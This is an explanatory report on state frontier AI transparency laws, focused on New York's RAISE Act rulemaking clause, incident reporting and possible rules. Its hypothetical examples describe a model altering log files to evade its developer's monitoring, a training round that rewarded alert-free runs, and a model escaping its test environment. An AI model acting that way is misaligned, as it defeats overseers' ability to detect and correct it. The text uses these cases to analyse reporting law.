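# Rulemaking Powers under Frontier AI Transparency Laws

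## What do frontier AI transparency laws require, and what is delegated rulemaking?

Frontier AI transparency laws require the developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage extreme risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Three US states have enacted such laws. California passed the first, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. None of these laws requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model, though New York and Illinois require the largest developers to register. Legislators rarely settle every detail of such duties, and they often give an agency the power to make further binding rules. This is called delegated rulemaking.

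The preference for disclosure grew out of a failed attempt at stricter regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a full shutdown capability and undergo annual audits, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group, and SB 53 was meant to implement the group's report. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new bill "a very light-touch approach". Much of SB 53's wording reappears in the New York and Illinois statutes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the three laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

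### Which developers and which dangers

The coverage definitions are nearly identical in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the California text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier model is a broadly capable AI model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

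Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Small frontier developers must report incidents to the state and publish a basic report on each model, while large ones have considerably more obligations. The main fines in all three statutes apply only to large frontier developers, so a small developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing those fines.

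Two definitions fix the kind of danger at issue. *Catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
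- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A *critical safety incident* is an event that a developer must report. Three of the four categories require that harm has already happened: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour) resulting in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth can apply before anyone is hurt, and covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it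 under the first category unless death or injury followed.

### The shared duties

Each large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, the central document under these laws. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what protections it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased model weights. The statutes set no minimum standard for most of these subjects, and the company chooses its own danger thresholds. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

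Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. Companies that already publish a "system card" or "model card", the technical document that commonly accompanies a release, can include the information there.

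The public learns little from either document about a model that a company uses only internally, perhaps for months before release. Large developers must therefore also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and both they and incident reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

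The differences between the states lie mostly in dates, deadlines and recipients:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
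| Ordinary deadline for an incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed at least every two years | Renewed at least every year |
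| Maximum main fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Only Illinois requires annual independent audits. Developers there must report incidents starting January 1, 2027, but the framework requirement takes effect later.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers pass changes she had negotiated with them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They did so through a "chapter amendment", New York's term for this kind of follow-up statute, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the earlier text with a new one, effective 1 January 2027. It removed the ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable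 risk of critical harm" and the fines of up to $30 million that the Future of Privacy Forum had described in the original bill. Readers may need to check which version a commentary describes. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still gives New York the earlier threshold of 100 deaths or injuries, but the current threshold is more than 50.

### Statute, rule, guidance and framework

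A developer has to read several kinds of documents to work out its obligations. The documents differ in who writes them and how binding they are.

A statute is a law that the legislature passes and the governor ordinarily signs. Only further legislation can change it. To let an agency make binding requirements, the legislature includes an enabling clause, which grants the power and sets its limits. New York's clause authorises rules to implement the Act. It also lets the regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), consider additional reporting or publication requirements.

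A rule, also called a regulation, is a binding general requirement that an agency adopts through a legally prescribed procedure. Another DFS rulemaking, still under way, shows how long that procedure can take. New York enacted a statute on "buy now, pay later" lending in May 2025. DFS asked for information that July, circulated a draft in February 2026 and formally proposed its rule on 15 July 2026, fourteen months after enactment, according to Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute* (2026). The lending statute takes effect only once DFS has adopted its rules, whereas the RAISE Act's duties apply from a fixed date whether or not DIGIT has made any rules.

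Guidance is an agency's published explanation of how it reads or applies the law. It isn't binding, although a company that ignores it risks an unfavorable reaction from the agency. The RAISE Act, for example, requires internal-use summaries every three months but sets no filing date. In its current guidance, DFS asks for them within 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The statute also permits another reasonable schedule if the developer requests it and the office agrees.

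The company's own framework differs from the others because a private business writes it. But a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces the same fines as one that fails to report an incident. The Attorney General can enforce even promises the company made voluntarily, for as long as they remain in the framework.

### One incident, four layers

Incident reporting in New York shows how these documents work together. Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased frontier model to write software for its own staff, and an engineer finds that the model has been altering log files to keep the company's monitoring system from flagging its behaviour.

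Whether the company has to report this depends first on the statute. Nobody has been hurt, so the only relevant type of incident is deception of the developer, which must be reported only if the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If it does, the company has 72 hours to report from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. DIGIT cannot extend that deadline to 15 days by rule. The statute also sets the basic contents of the reporting form: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether internal use was involved.

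At present, a developer that learns more after its first report of a critical safety incident may amend the report but does not have to. A rule might require a follow-up account of what the company found and repaired, since the New York State Legislature named post-incident information as something the regulator may consider requiring. DIGIT may also adopt a rule making a federal equivalence designation, a finding that compliance with a named federal reporting standard satisfies the state's duty. A developer that had declared its intention to use the federal standard would then follow it and send New York copies of its reports when it files them.

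Guidance could help with the engineer's more immediate problem, which is that "reasonable belief" is vague. It is unclear whether the clock starts when one employee becomes suspicious or when a safety team has confirmed the finding. DIGIT could publish its view with examples, but a developer could still argue for a different reading in court, because it is bound by the statute's wording rather than the guidance.

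The framework governs the developer's internal process and must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which may include whom an engineer alerts and who decides whether to report. A developer cannot use its framework to extend the statutory reporting deadline, but it can commit to a shorter one. If it committed to reporting within 24 hours and took 60 hours, it would meet the statutory deadline but appear to breach its own framework, which is itself a ground for a fine.

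### Why legislatures delegate

Legislatures delegate rulemaking partly because agencies can give it more time and expertise. Legislators deal with every subject the state governs and cannot spend months on the layout of an incident form, but an agency can hire people to do that work. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that Hochul's first full-time appointment to DIGIT, in September 2026, was a deputy director for the RAISE Act, who joined DFS staff with experience in cybersecurity and technology regulation. A new state research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

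The technology also changes faster than statutes do. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". An agency with rulemaking power can respond without waiting for a new bill, although the lending example suggests that this may still take more than a year.

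Delegation can also let a legislature pass a law before everyone has agreed on all of it. The original RAISE Act required developers to publish their safety protocols and transmit copies of them, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended Act requires large developers to publish their frameworks, but DIGIT may consider requiring them to send it copies. This leaves the decision to the regulator, though the text does not show whether the negotiators disagreed about it or simply put it off.

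Delegation makes the law less predictable, since a developer cannot tell from today's statute everything it will have to file in three years. It also weakens direct democratic control, because voters do not elect the officials who write the rules. California's legislature kept that control over who is covered. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General revise the key definitions by rule, but under the final law a state department recommends changes and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

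## What powers does New York's RAISE Act give its regulator?

New York's legislature, like California's, kept the power to decide which developers the law covers, but it gave its regulator more discretion over what those developers must disclose. Most of that discretion comes from section 1429 of the General Business Law, which has two sentences. The first lets the regulator make rules to carry out the Act. The second concerns additional reporting and publication requirements, but its wording leaves unclear whether the regulator may impose them or only consider them.

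The clause dates from the March 2026 chapter amendment (S8828 in the Senate, A9449 in the Assembly). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) showed the same wording on 8 August 2026.

### Rules to implement the Act

The first sentence of the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) authorises the office "to adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed". "This article" means the whole RAISE Act. The Act defines the "office" only as one within DFS that reports to the department's superintendent and is tasked with implementing the article. DIGIT fills that role. Governor Hochul announced it in her 2026 State of the State address, according to WRFA.

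The scope of the rulemaking power depends on the word "implement". A rule implements a provision when it settles something the provision needs in order to work. For example, the Act counts a company's revenue together with its affiliates' revenue and defines an affiliate by who controls whom, but it does not define control. A rule could specify how large a shareholding counts as control. A rule requiring annual independent audits would be much harder to defend, because no provision of the New York Act requires an audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill as introduced required large developers to retain third-party auditors, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

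The office can also choose to make no rules. By contrast, a clause in the same code, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1505* (2024), provides that the Attorney General "shall promulgate" rules, and the article it belongs to takes effect only 180 days after she has done so. Section 1429 is closer to the clause in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1524* (2026), which authorises the Attorney General to make rules necessary to "effectuate and enforce" an article. Section 1429 does not mention enforcement, probably because the Attorney General, not DIGIT, brings the main enforcement cases. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit for those cases on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

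Section 1429 takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the rest of the Act. DFS has so far used guidance and an online portal. A compliance guide that the National Law Review published after James's announcement covers both and mentions no adopted rule. So nobody has yet had reason to test the clause in court.

### What "may consider" could mean

Under the second sentence, the office must first determine that "doing so" will facilitate safety and transparency, consistent with the Act's underlying purpose. If it does, it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" for information that serves the same ends.

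The condition is easy to meet. In its findings, the New York State Legislature said that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information, called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", and stated its intent to create more transparency. Almost any requirement to disclose safety information fits that purpose. But the sentence joins "safety" and "transparency" with "and", so the office would be wise to explain how a new requirement helps with both.

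The sentence also covers only reporting and publication. Even read as broadly as possible, it does not let the office order a developer to run a particular test, hire an auditor or delay a release. The office could at most ask for information about those things.

That leaves the verb. There are at least three ways to read "may consider".

**A power to impose new duties.** On this reading, the sentence itself grants a power, separate from the power to implement. The section's heading, "Rulemaking authority", supports this reading. So does the condition that the office first determine that considering a requirement will "facilitate safety and transparency". Considering a requirement without adopting it makes nobody safer and discloses nothing, so the condition makes more sense if the office can go on to adopt what it has considered.

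But the legislature used plainer words in section 1422 of the same Act, under which the office "may adopt regulations" designating federal reporting standards as equivalent to New York's. Lawyers usually presume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words, and a developer would ask why the drafters wrote "adopt" there and "consider" here.

A developer resisting a new duty would argue that "consider" has its ordinary meaning. The office may study whether more disclosure would help and, if it finds that it would, take the idea to the legislature. This reading respects the contrast with "may adopt". It also fits a compromise in which negotiators could not agree on a duty but agreed that the office should study the question.

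But an agency can study an issue without statutory permission. The Act also already provides a way to propose new legislation, since the office's annual report must include any recommended updates to the article. If section 1429 only authorized study, it would add almost nothing. One of its examples, whether companies should send the office a copy of a document they already publish, is also a strange subject for a study.

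The second sentence of section 1429 can be read as confirming the implementing power. On this reading, the power to adopt rules comes entirely from the first sentence, and the second makes clear that the office may use it for additional disclosure. Section 1422, as given in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), is a useful parallel. It says the office "may transmit" incident reports to other government bodies and "shall consider transmitting" them to the Attorney General. "May transmit" gives the office the power to send reports, including to the Attorney General, and "consider" concerns how the office uses that power. Section 1429 has the same structure, with "adopt" in one sentence and "consider" in the next.

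The objection is that a requirement additional to the Act does not obviously implement it. If the first sentence of section 1429 already allowed such requirements, the second would be unnecessary, and if it did not, a confirmation could not extend it. The best reply is that the legislature wanted to remove a doubt. Under section 1422, a developer "may" file an amended incident report when it learns more, so a developer could argue that a rule making follow-up reports compulsory contradicts the Act instead of implementing it. The second sentence of section 1429 makes that argument considerably weaker.

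Much depends on the choice. Suppose, for example, that DIGIT adopted a rule requiring large developers to report twice a year how many of their staff work on safety.

- If the sentence is a power to impose duties, the rule needs only the office's determination that the report would facilitate safety and transparency.
- If it is a confirmation, the rule must also implement some provision of the Act. DIGIT could point to the requirement that frameworks cover internal governance, but the link is thin.
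- If it is an invitation to study, the rule is invalid, and DIGIT would have to ask the legislature for a new law.

A rule requiring developers to submit their frameworks would be valid under either of the broader readings, because the Act already requires these frameworks and lists submitting them as an example.

The confirmation reading fits the text best. It gives "consider" the same meaning as in section 1422, and it gives both sentences an effect. The invitation to study is the weakest of the three readings, though the word "consider" hurts the state's case and any developer that sued would rely on it. How much weight the contrast between "adopt" and "consider" deserves also depends on how carefully the drafters chose their words, and there are signs of haste. For instance, section 1428 sets a penalty for operating a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines, though it does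 define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer".

Early commentary, which is not binding, leans towards reading the Act as giving the regulator real rulemaking power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the rulemaking authority as broad, and MultiState presents the additional requirements as a specific part of the authority to adopt regulations.

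### The three examples

Section 1429 ends with a list of examples of what the office may consider, introduced by "including but not limited to". The office may therefore consider requirements that are not on the list, provided they concern reporting or publication and meet the condition about safety and transparency. A court might still use the examples to infer what kind of requirement the legislature had in mind.

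The examples are hard to parse. As printed, they are "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols", and a duty on developers to send DIGIT their frameworks. The commas separate these into three items, and the second is ambiguous. "Sharing plans" could mean plans for sharing something, such as a company's procedure for warning other developers about a dangerous flaw. It could also mean handing over plans and protocols, in which case the Act doesn't specify which plans or who receives them.

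Alternatively, the first comma may be a mistake. Without it, the opening words describe a single item, namely plans and protocols for sharing information after a critical safety incident. "Information sharing" is a common phrase in security regulation, and it reads more naturally than "sharing plans" standing alone. The drafters also put a stray comma after "including but not limited to", so this one could be an error too. On this reading there are only two examples, and a developer's duty to report what it learned after an incident is no longer clearly one of them. The developer would instead have to produce a plan for sharing such information.

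Because the list is open-ended, the office can ask for post-incident information as an unlisted requirement even if the commas are read to exclude it from the listed examples. The listed examples are easier to defend because the legislature named them.

"Sharing" probably does not refer to what the office itself does with reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) argues that the state could pass confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. The office does not need section 1429 for that, because section 1422 separately lets it transmit incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governmental entities.

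The Act does not require developers to file the frameworks they publish, but The Paypers described the new state research centre's task as reviewing frameworks "submitted by companies". That may just be loose wording, since reviewers can download a published framework. If the state does want to require companies to submit them, it needs a legal basis, and section 1429 is the obvious place to look for one.

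### Smaller powers elsewhere in the Act

Several other provisions leave particular matters to the office, or in one case to DFS as a whole. They get less attention than section 1429, but some are worded more clearly.

| Subject | What the regulator decides | Limits in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statements (section 1428) | Their form, how developers file them and what information they contain | They must at least identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts |
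| Critical safety incident reports (section 1422) | The mechanism that developers and the public use | It must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and any link to internal use |
| Internal-use summaries (section 1422) | A confidential filing mechanism, and whether to agree to a schedule other than every three months | The developer must request the other schedule in writing, and it must be reasonable |
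| Onward transmission (section 1422) | Which other government bodies receive reports and summaries | The office must consider the Attorney General |
| Federal equivalence designation (section 1422) | Which federal reporting standards can replace the state's | The federal standard must be substantially equivalent or stricter |
| Cost assessments (section 1428) | How much each large developer pays towards the cost of administering the Act | The shares must be pro rata |

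The disclosure statement may be the most useful of these. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires it to contain "all the information required by the office". This provision does not use the phrase "may consider", and the office does not have to determine that the information would facilitate safety and transparency. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. After notice and a hearing, the office can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file a statement as required or to correct false information.

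So DIGIT could try to use the registration form to ask for more than registration details, such as which frontier models a company is currently training. A developer would answer that the listed contents only cover who the company is and how to reach it, and that a general phrase about "information" should not turn a registration form into a safety report. That argument is reasonable, especially since the legislature covered additional reporting in a separate section, and it gets stronger as the questions move further from identity and ownership. Adding questions also creates continuing work, because a developer must renew its statement every two years and whenever the information in it materially changes.

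Only the developer can start the process of setting an alternative schedule for its internal-use summaries, so the office cannot use this power to demand monthly summaries from a company it is worried about. Any alternative schedule is an individual arrangement between one company and the regulator, not a general rule.

MultiState found no cost assessment in earlier versions of the bill or in California's law. The Act does not set a cap or specify what the shares should be in proportion to. If five developers registered, a company with half of the group's combined revenue would pay 20 percent of the costs if DFS divided them equally, but half if DFS divided them by revenue. A rule setting out the formula would be a straightforward use of the power to implement the Act.

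### What the office cannot change

The legislature fixed who the law applies to and how severe it is. A rule cannot lower the threshold of 10^26 operations to cover smaller models, raise the $500 million revenue line to exempt a growing company, or add a new type of event to the definition of a critical safety incident. The office could issue a rule explaining what "loss of control" means, but an explanation so broad that it removed the requirement of death or bodily injury would amend the definition. The statute also sets the exemptions for academic research at accredited colleges and for Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium.

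The 72-hour and 24-hour reporting deadlines are also fixed. A rule creating an additional report would presumably have to set a deadline for it.

The office's one formal way to press for changes to these terms is an annual report, which must include any updates to the Act that the office recommends. Starting on 1 January 2028, it must send the report to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house and the senior members of two committees. If DIGIT concluded that dangerous models no longer needed 10^26 operations to train, it could say so in the report, but the legislature would decide whether to change the Act. Changes may come from elsewhere before the first report. WRFA reported in September 2026 that Hochul was exploring ways to build on the Act.

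The act leaves some decisions to large developers rather than to the office. Each one has to describe in its framework how it determines that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. A rule with a single definition of "substantially modified" would interfere with that, and a developer could argue that the legislature had already assigned the question to the companies. The same problem would arise if the office set the thresholds at which a company considers a model's capabilities dangerous.

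The statute also sets the maximum penalties, but it is less clear whether they apply when a large developer ignores a duty that only a rule creates. Section 1427 covers failure to publish or transmit a document when doing so is required "under this article". The state would argue that a document required by a valid rule is required under the article that authorised the rule, and this seems the better view. But the legislature specified that when a developer chooses to follow a designated federal standard, failing to meet it "shall constitute a violation of this article". A developer facing a fine would point out that the legislature wrote nothing similar about rules under section 1429.

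Section 1429 does not prevent the office from considering requirements for small frontier developers as well. But a rule cannot extend the main fines to them, so a small developer would not face a fine for breaking a new requirement.

### How the clause came about

The bill that passed in June 2025 had a different regulator. It required developers to publish safety documents, take steps to follow them and disclose safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Its list of reportable events was broader than the present one. According to the National Law Review, it included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model. JD Supra reported that the fines were also higher, at up to $10 million for a first violation.

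In December, Hochul agreed to sign the bill only if lawmakers rewrote it. In her approval memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, say she actively uses chapter amendments to sign bills she might otherwise have vetoed. They also quote a passage that starts the 72-hour clock at a determination that an incident has occurred. The enacted text adds "reasonable belief" as a trigger.

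City & State New York (2025) reported that Governor Hochul's opening proposal in the negotiations was nearly a copy of California's SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators then won back some measures that went beyond California's law. Davis Polk lists the grant of rulemaking power among the notable differences between the two states' laws, so section 1429 probably came from the negotiations rather than from SB 53. Legislators may have won it, but Hochul also had reason to want it, since the office that holds the power is in a department of her administration.

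The amendment reached the legislature on 6 January 2026 and passed its second house on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Section 1429 has the same wording in the Assembly bill as in the current code. There is no earlier draft of the "may consider" sentence for comparison, though such a draft would have been the most direct evidence of what the negotiators meant.

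The memorandum is weaker evidence, because the governor's complaint about vagueness is consistent with wanting DIGIT to have an open-ended power to create new duties or with wanting to withhold it. A developer could argue that a governor who objected to vagueness would hardly have agreed to such a power. But she was objecting to the June bill, and the amendment addressed her complaint by defining the covered models and companies with numbers and by narrowing the list of incidents. Rules are also a normal way to make a law more specific.

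More revealingly, the June bill's requirement that developers send the state copies of their safety protocols survives only as an example in section 1429, on rulemaking. Negotiators who wanted to be rid of the duty could have left it out entirely, so its inclusion there suggests that they expected the office to be able to restore it. This weakens the objection a developer could make to a rule restoring the duty, that the industry had escaped it as part of a bargain.

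## What additional reporting or publication could New York require by rule?

DIGIT could require developers to send it their frameworks, which would burden them very little. Other reports it might demand would reveal far more, and some measures that politicians have discussed, such as an AI "kill switch", fall outside section 1429. All of this assumes that "may consider" lets DIGIT impose disclosure duties by rule. That is the better reading, but no court has tested it.

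Section 1429 covers only reporting and publication, so it matters whether a rule requires disclosure or action. A rule requires only disclosure if a company can comply by writing a document and sending or publishing it, without changing how it builds, tests or releases its models. For example, a company can comply with a rule to state how quickly it can shut down a model even if its answer is that it can't. If the rule instead requires it to be able to shut the model down within an hour, the company may need to rebuild its systems.

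The distinction is less clear when a rule requires information the developer doesn't have. Requiring the results of a particular experiment would force the developer to run it. A carefully drafted rule would therefore require only what the developer already knows or can find in its own records.

### Copies of frameworks

Sending DIGIT a copy of each published framework would help with enforcement, even though its staff can already download one. The Attorney General can seek a fine when a developer breaks its own framework, so she needs to know which version applied on a given day. The developer's website may not show this, because websites change and the developer must publish and justify a new version only when the changes are "material." The developer makes the first judgment about what is material. A rule could require it to send DIGIT every version on the day it takes effect, with even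 small edits marked.

DIGIT could also ask developers for the material they redact from published documents. Section 1421, in the text published by the New York State Senate, lets a developer redact a document it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This right to redact applies when a developer "publishes" a document, which does not include sending it to a regulator.

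There would be little reason to make companies keep the unredacted text for five years unless the state might one day ask to see it. A developer would reasonably object that the legislature required companies only to keep the text, not to hand it over.

DIGIT and probably the Binghamton research centre would receive the copy. Producing it would take developers very little work. California and New York require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so a developer can send New York a document it already maintains for both states. The unredacted version also exists already, and the main drawback of sending it is the risk of a leak.

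### Plans for sharing information

The Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents only to public bodies. When death or serious injury is imminent, developers must warn the police or another authority within 24 hours and still report to the state within 72 hours, according to DFS guidance described in Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A business whose systems a model has broken into, or another developer whose model has the same flaw, may not be told about the incident.

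If "sharing plans and protocols" means plans for sharing information, a rule could require each large developer to file one. The plan might state which outside parties the developer would warn, how soon, and which technical details it would share. DIGIT would receive the full plan. The public version could be a single page with an emergency contact, which is probably what an outside business would need most. Writing the plan would take little effort, but keeping it usable would take more, because someone has to update the contacts and lawyers have to check what competing companies may tell one another.

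A rule requiring developers to carry out their sharing plans would be harder to defend. A warning to a competitor is a kind of report, and section 1429 does not specify who must receive the additional reports. But every report the Act itself requires goes to a public body, and a court might hesitate to treat messages between private companies as "reporting." However, if a developer included its sharing plan in its framework, ignoring the plan would breach the framework, and the Attorney General could seek a fine.

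The phrase might instead mean that developers hand over their plans and protocols. DIGIT could then ask for the internal procedures behind the framework, such as the instructions engineers follow when a test result crosses a danger threshold. These procedures are more revealing and more sensitive than a published framework. A rule would have to specify which plans it covers.

### Post-incident reports: a worked example

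The initial incident report can be very short. Three days after discovering a problem, a company often doesn't yet know what went wrong, so it may have little to report beyond the basic facts the statute requires. The company doesn't have to amend the report later.

A rule on post-incident information could fill this gap. The following version is an illustration, not a DIGIT proposal.

| Element | Illustrative rule |
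|---|---|
| Who must file | Large frontier developers |
| Trigger | The developer has filed, or should have filed, a critical safety incident report under section 1422 |
| Deadline | 30 days after the initial report was due |
| Contents | A timeline; the model and version; the cause, as far as the developer knows it; the safeguards that failed; any harm; repairs made and planned, with dates; any change to the framework |
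| Confidentiality | The developer files through DIGIT's secure incident portal and marks its trade secrets; DIGIT publishes only anonymised, aggregated information |
| Update duty | A correction within 10 days of learning that the report is materially wrong or incomplete, and a closing report once the repairs are finished |

In the earlier example, a model altered log files to avoid its developer's monitoring. Suppose the developer forms a reasonable belief at 9 a.m. on 3 March 2027 that this was a critical safety incident. Its initial report is due by 9 a.m. on 6 March, and its post-incident report by 5 April. By then its engineers have found the likely cause, a late round of training that rewarded the model for runs that raised no alerts. The post-incident report explains this, identifies the monitoring tool that failed and gives a date for replacing it.

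On 20 April the company discovers that an older model, which its customers use, does the same thing. Its post-incident report is now materially incomplete, and the company has until 30 April to correct it. Without the rule, the company would not have to report this discovery unless the older model's behaviour was itself a critical safety incident, which would start a new 72-hour reporting period.

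Several of these choices are meant to keep the rule within the statute. The trigger uses the existing definition of a critical safety incident without expanding it. The words "or should have filed" prevent a company that misses the first deadline from avoiding the second. The compulsory update applies only to the new report, so amending the initial one remains optional. DFS's cybersecurity rule already has a similar update duty for the banks and insurers it supervises.

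The rule leaves out small developers because the main fines don't apply to them. This is a weakness, since an incident at a small developer could be as serious as one at a large developer. DIGIT could include them and rely on them to comply without the threat of those fines.

The company would do most of the investigation anyway. The extra work is explaining the findings to an outsider, having lawyers check the report and keeping it up to date. The engineers who know enough to write the report would also be repairing the fault, which is a good reason to allow 30 days rather than ten. The report could also become evidence against the company. The Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, but it preserves their rights under other laws, and an injured person's lawyers would want a written account of which safeguards failed.

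Large developers would also pay for DIGIT to read the reports, because DFS charges them for administering the Act. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* puts the state's implementation budget at $10.4 million, which covers IT systems and staff. If DFS recovered all of that from five developers in equal shares, each would pay about $2.1 million. A few post-incident reports would add little to the cost, but a rule that generated hundreds might require more staff.

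### Redaction, public records and fines

Not all of the Act's protections and penalties fit a duty that DIGIT adds by rule, because the legislature wrote them for the duties it listed itself.

Redaction is the easiest problem to solve. The right to redact covers documents that a developer publishes "to comply with this section", meaning section 1421. If a rule under section 1429 required developers to publish an annual account of their safety incidents, the Act, read literally, would give them no right to remove trade secrets from it. DIGIT could solve this by copying the redaction clause into its rule. It could also require the new information as part of the transparency report, which section 1421 already covers, but only if the information plausibly belonged there.

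Public access to the documents is a harder problem, because an agency can't exempt records from New York's Freedom of Information Law by rule. The Act exempts reports of critical safety incidents that developers submit under section 1422 and reports on catastrophic risk from internal use. It cites section 1421 for the internal-use reports, but the duty to file them is in section 1422, so the citation looks like another drafting slip. The exemption doesn't mention frameworks. If DIGIT held an unredacted framework, the developer would have to rely on the law's general exemptions to keep it confidential, such as those for trade secrets and for records whose release could endanger someone's life.

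Those exemptions would probably protect the most sensitive passages. But an official, and perhaps a judge, would have to apply them passage by passage, so developers have a good argument against handing over unredacted frameworks. DIGIT might do better to routinely ask for the published version and request the redacted passages only when it has a specific concern.

The illustrative post-incident report has a stronger claim to the exemption because it is plainly a report of a critical safety incident, but the developer must also submit it "pursuant to" section 1422. Tying the report more closely to that section in DIGIT's rule would make its confidentiality safer, but would also make it more like the amended report that the section makes optional. A sensible compromise seems to be for DIGIT to use the section 1422 portal while relying on section 1429 for the power to compel the report, though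 a court might not accept this.

The provision on passing reports to other agencies exempts "any report" that DIGIT transmits to another governmental entity. Taken literally, this would exempt a report required only by rule once DIGIT had sent a copy to the Attorney General. But the surrounding sentences concern incident reports and internal-use summaries, so "any report" probably means one of those.

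A document required by a valid rule seems to count as one required "under this article". If so, a large developer that doesn't file it can face one of the Act's main fines. An incomplete report could lead to the same fine, because the Act penalises failure to transmit a "compliant" document. The state couldn't rely on the Act's separate ground for failing to report an incident, because that ground covers only incidents that section 1422 requires developers to report.

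If a court took the narrower view and held that no fine applied to the missing document, the state could still punish a large developer for misleading statements. Section 1421 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The prohibition isn't limited to documents that the Act requires. A large developer could then refuse to file a report without facing the main fine, yet face one if it filed a materially misleading report. The legislature could remove this odd incentive by adding a sentence stating that breaching a rule under section 1429 violates the article.

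### Near misses and the Hugging Face intrusion

Many events that would interest a regulator are not critical safety incidents, often because nobody was hurt. For example, a model might escape its test environment before staff contain it. A rule requiring reports of such near misses would impose a disclosure duty, which the open-ended list in section 1429 could cover.

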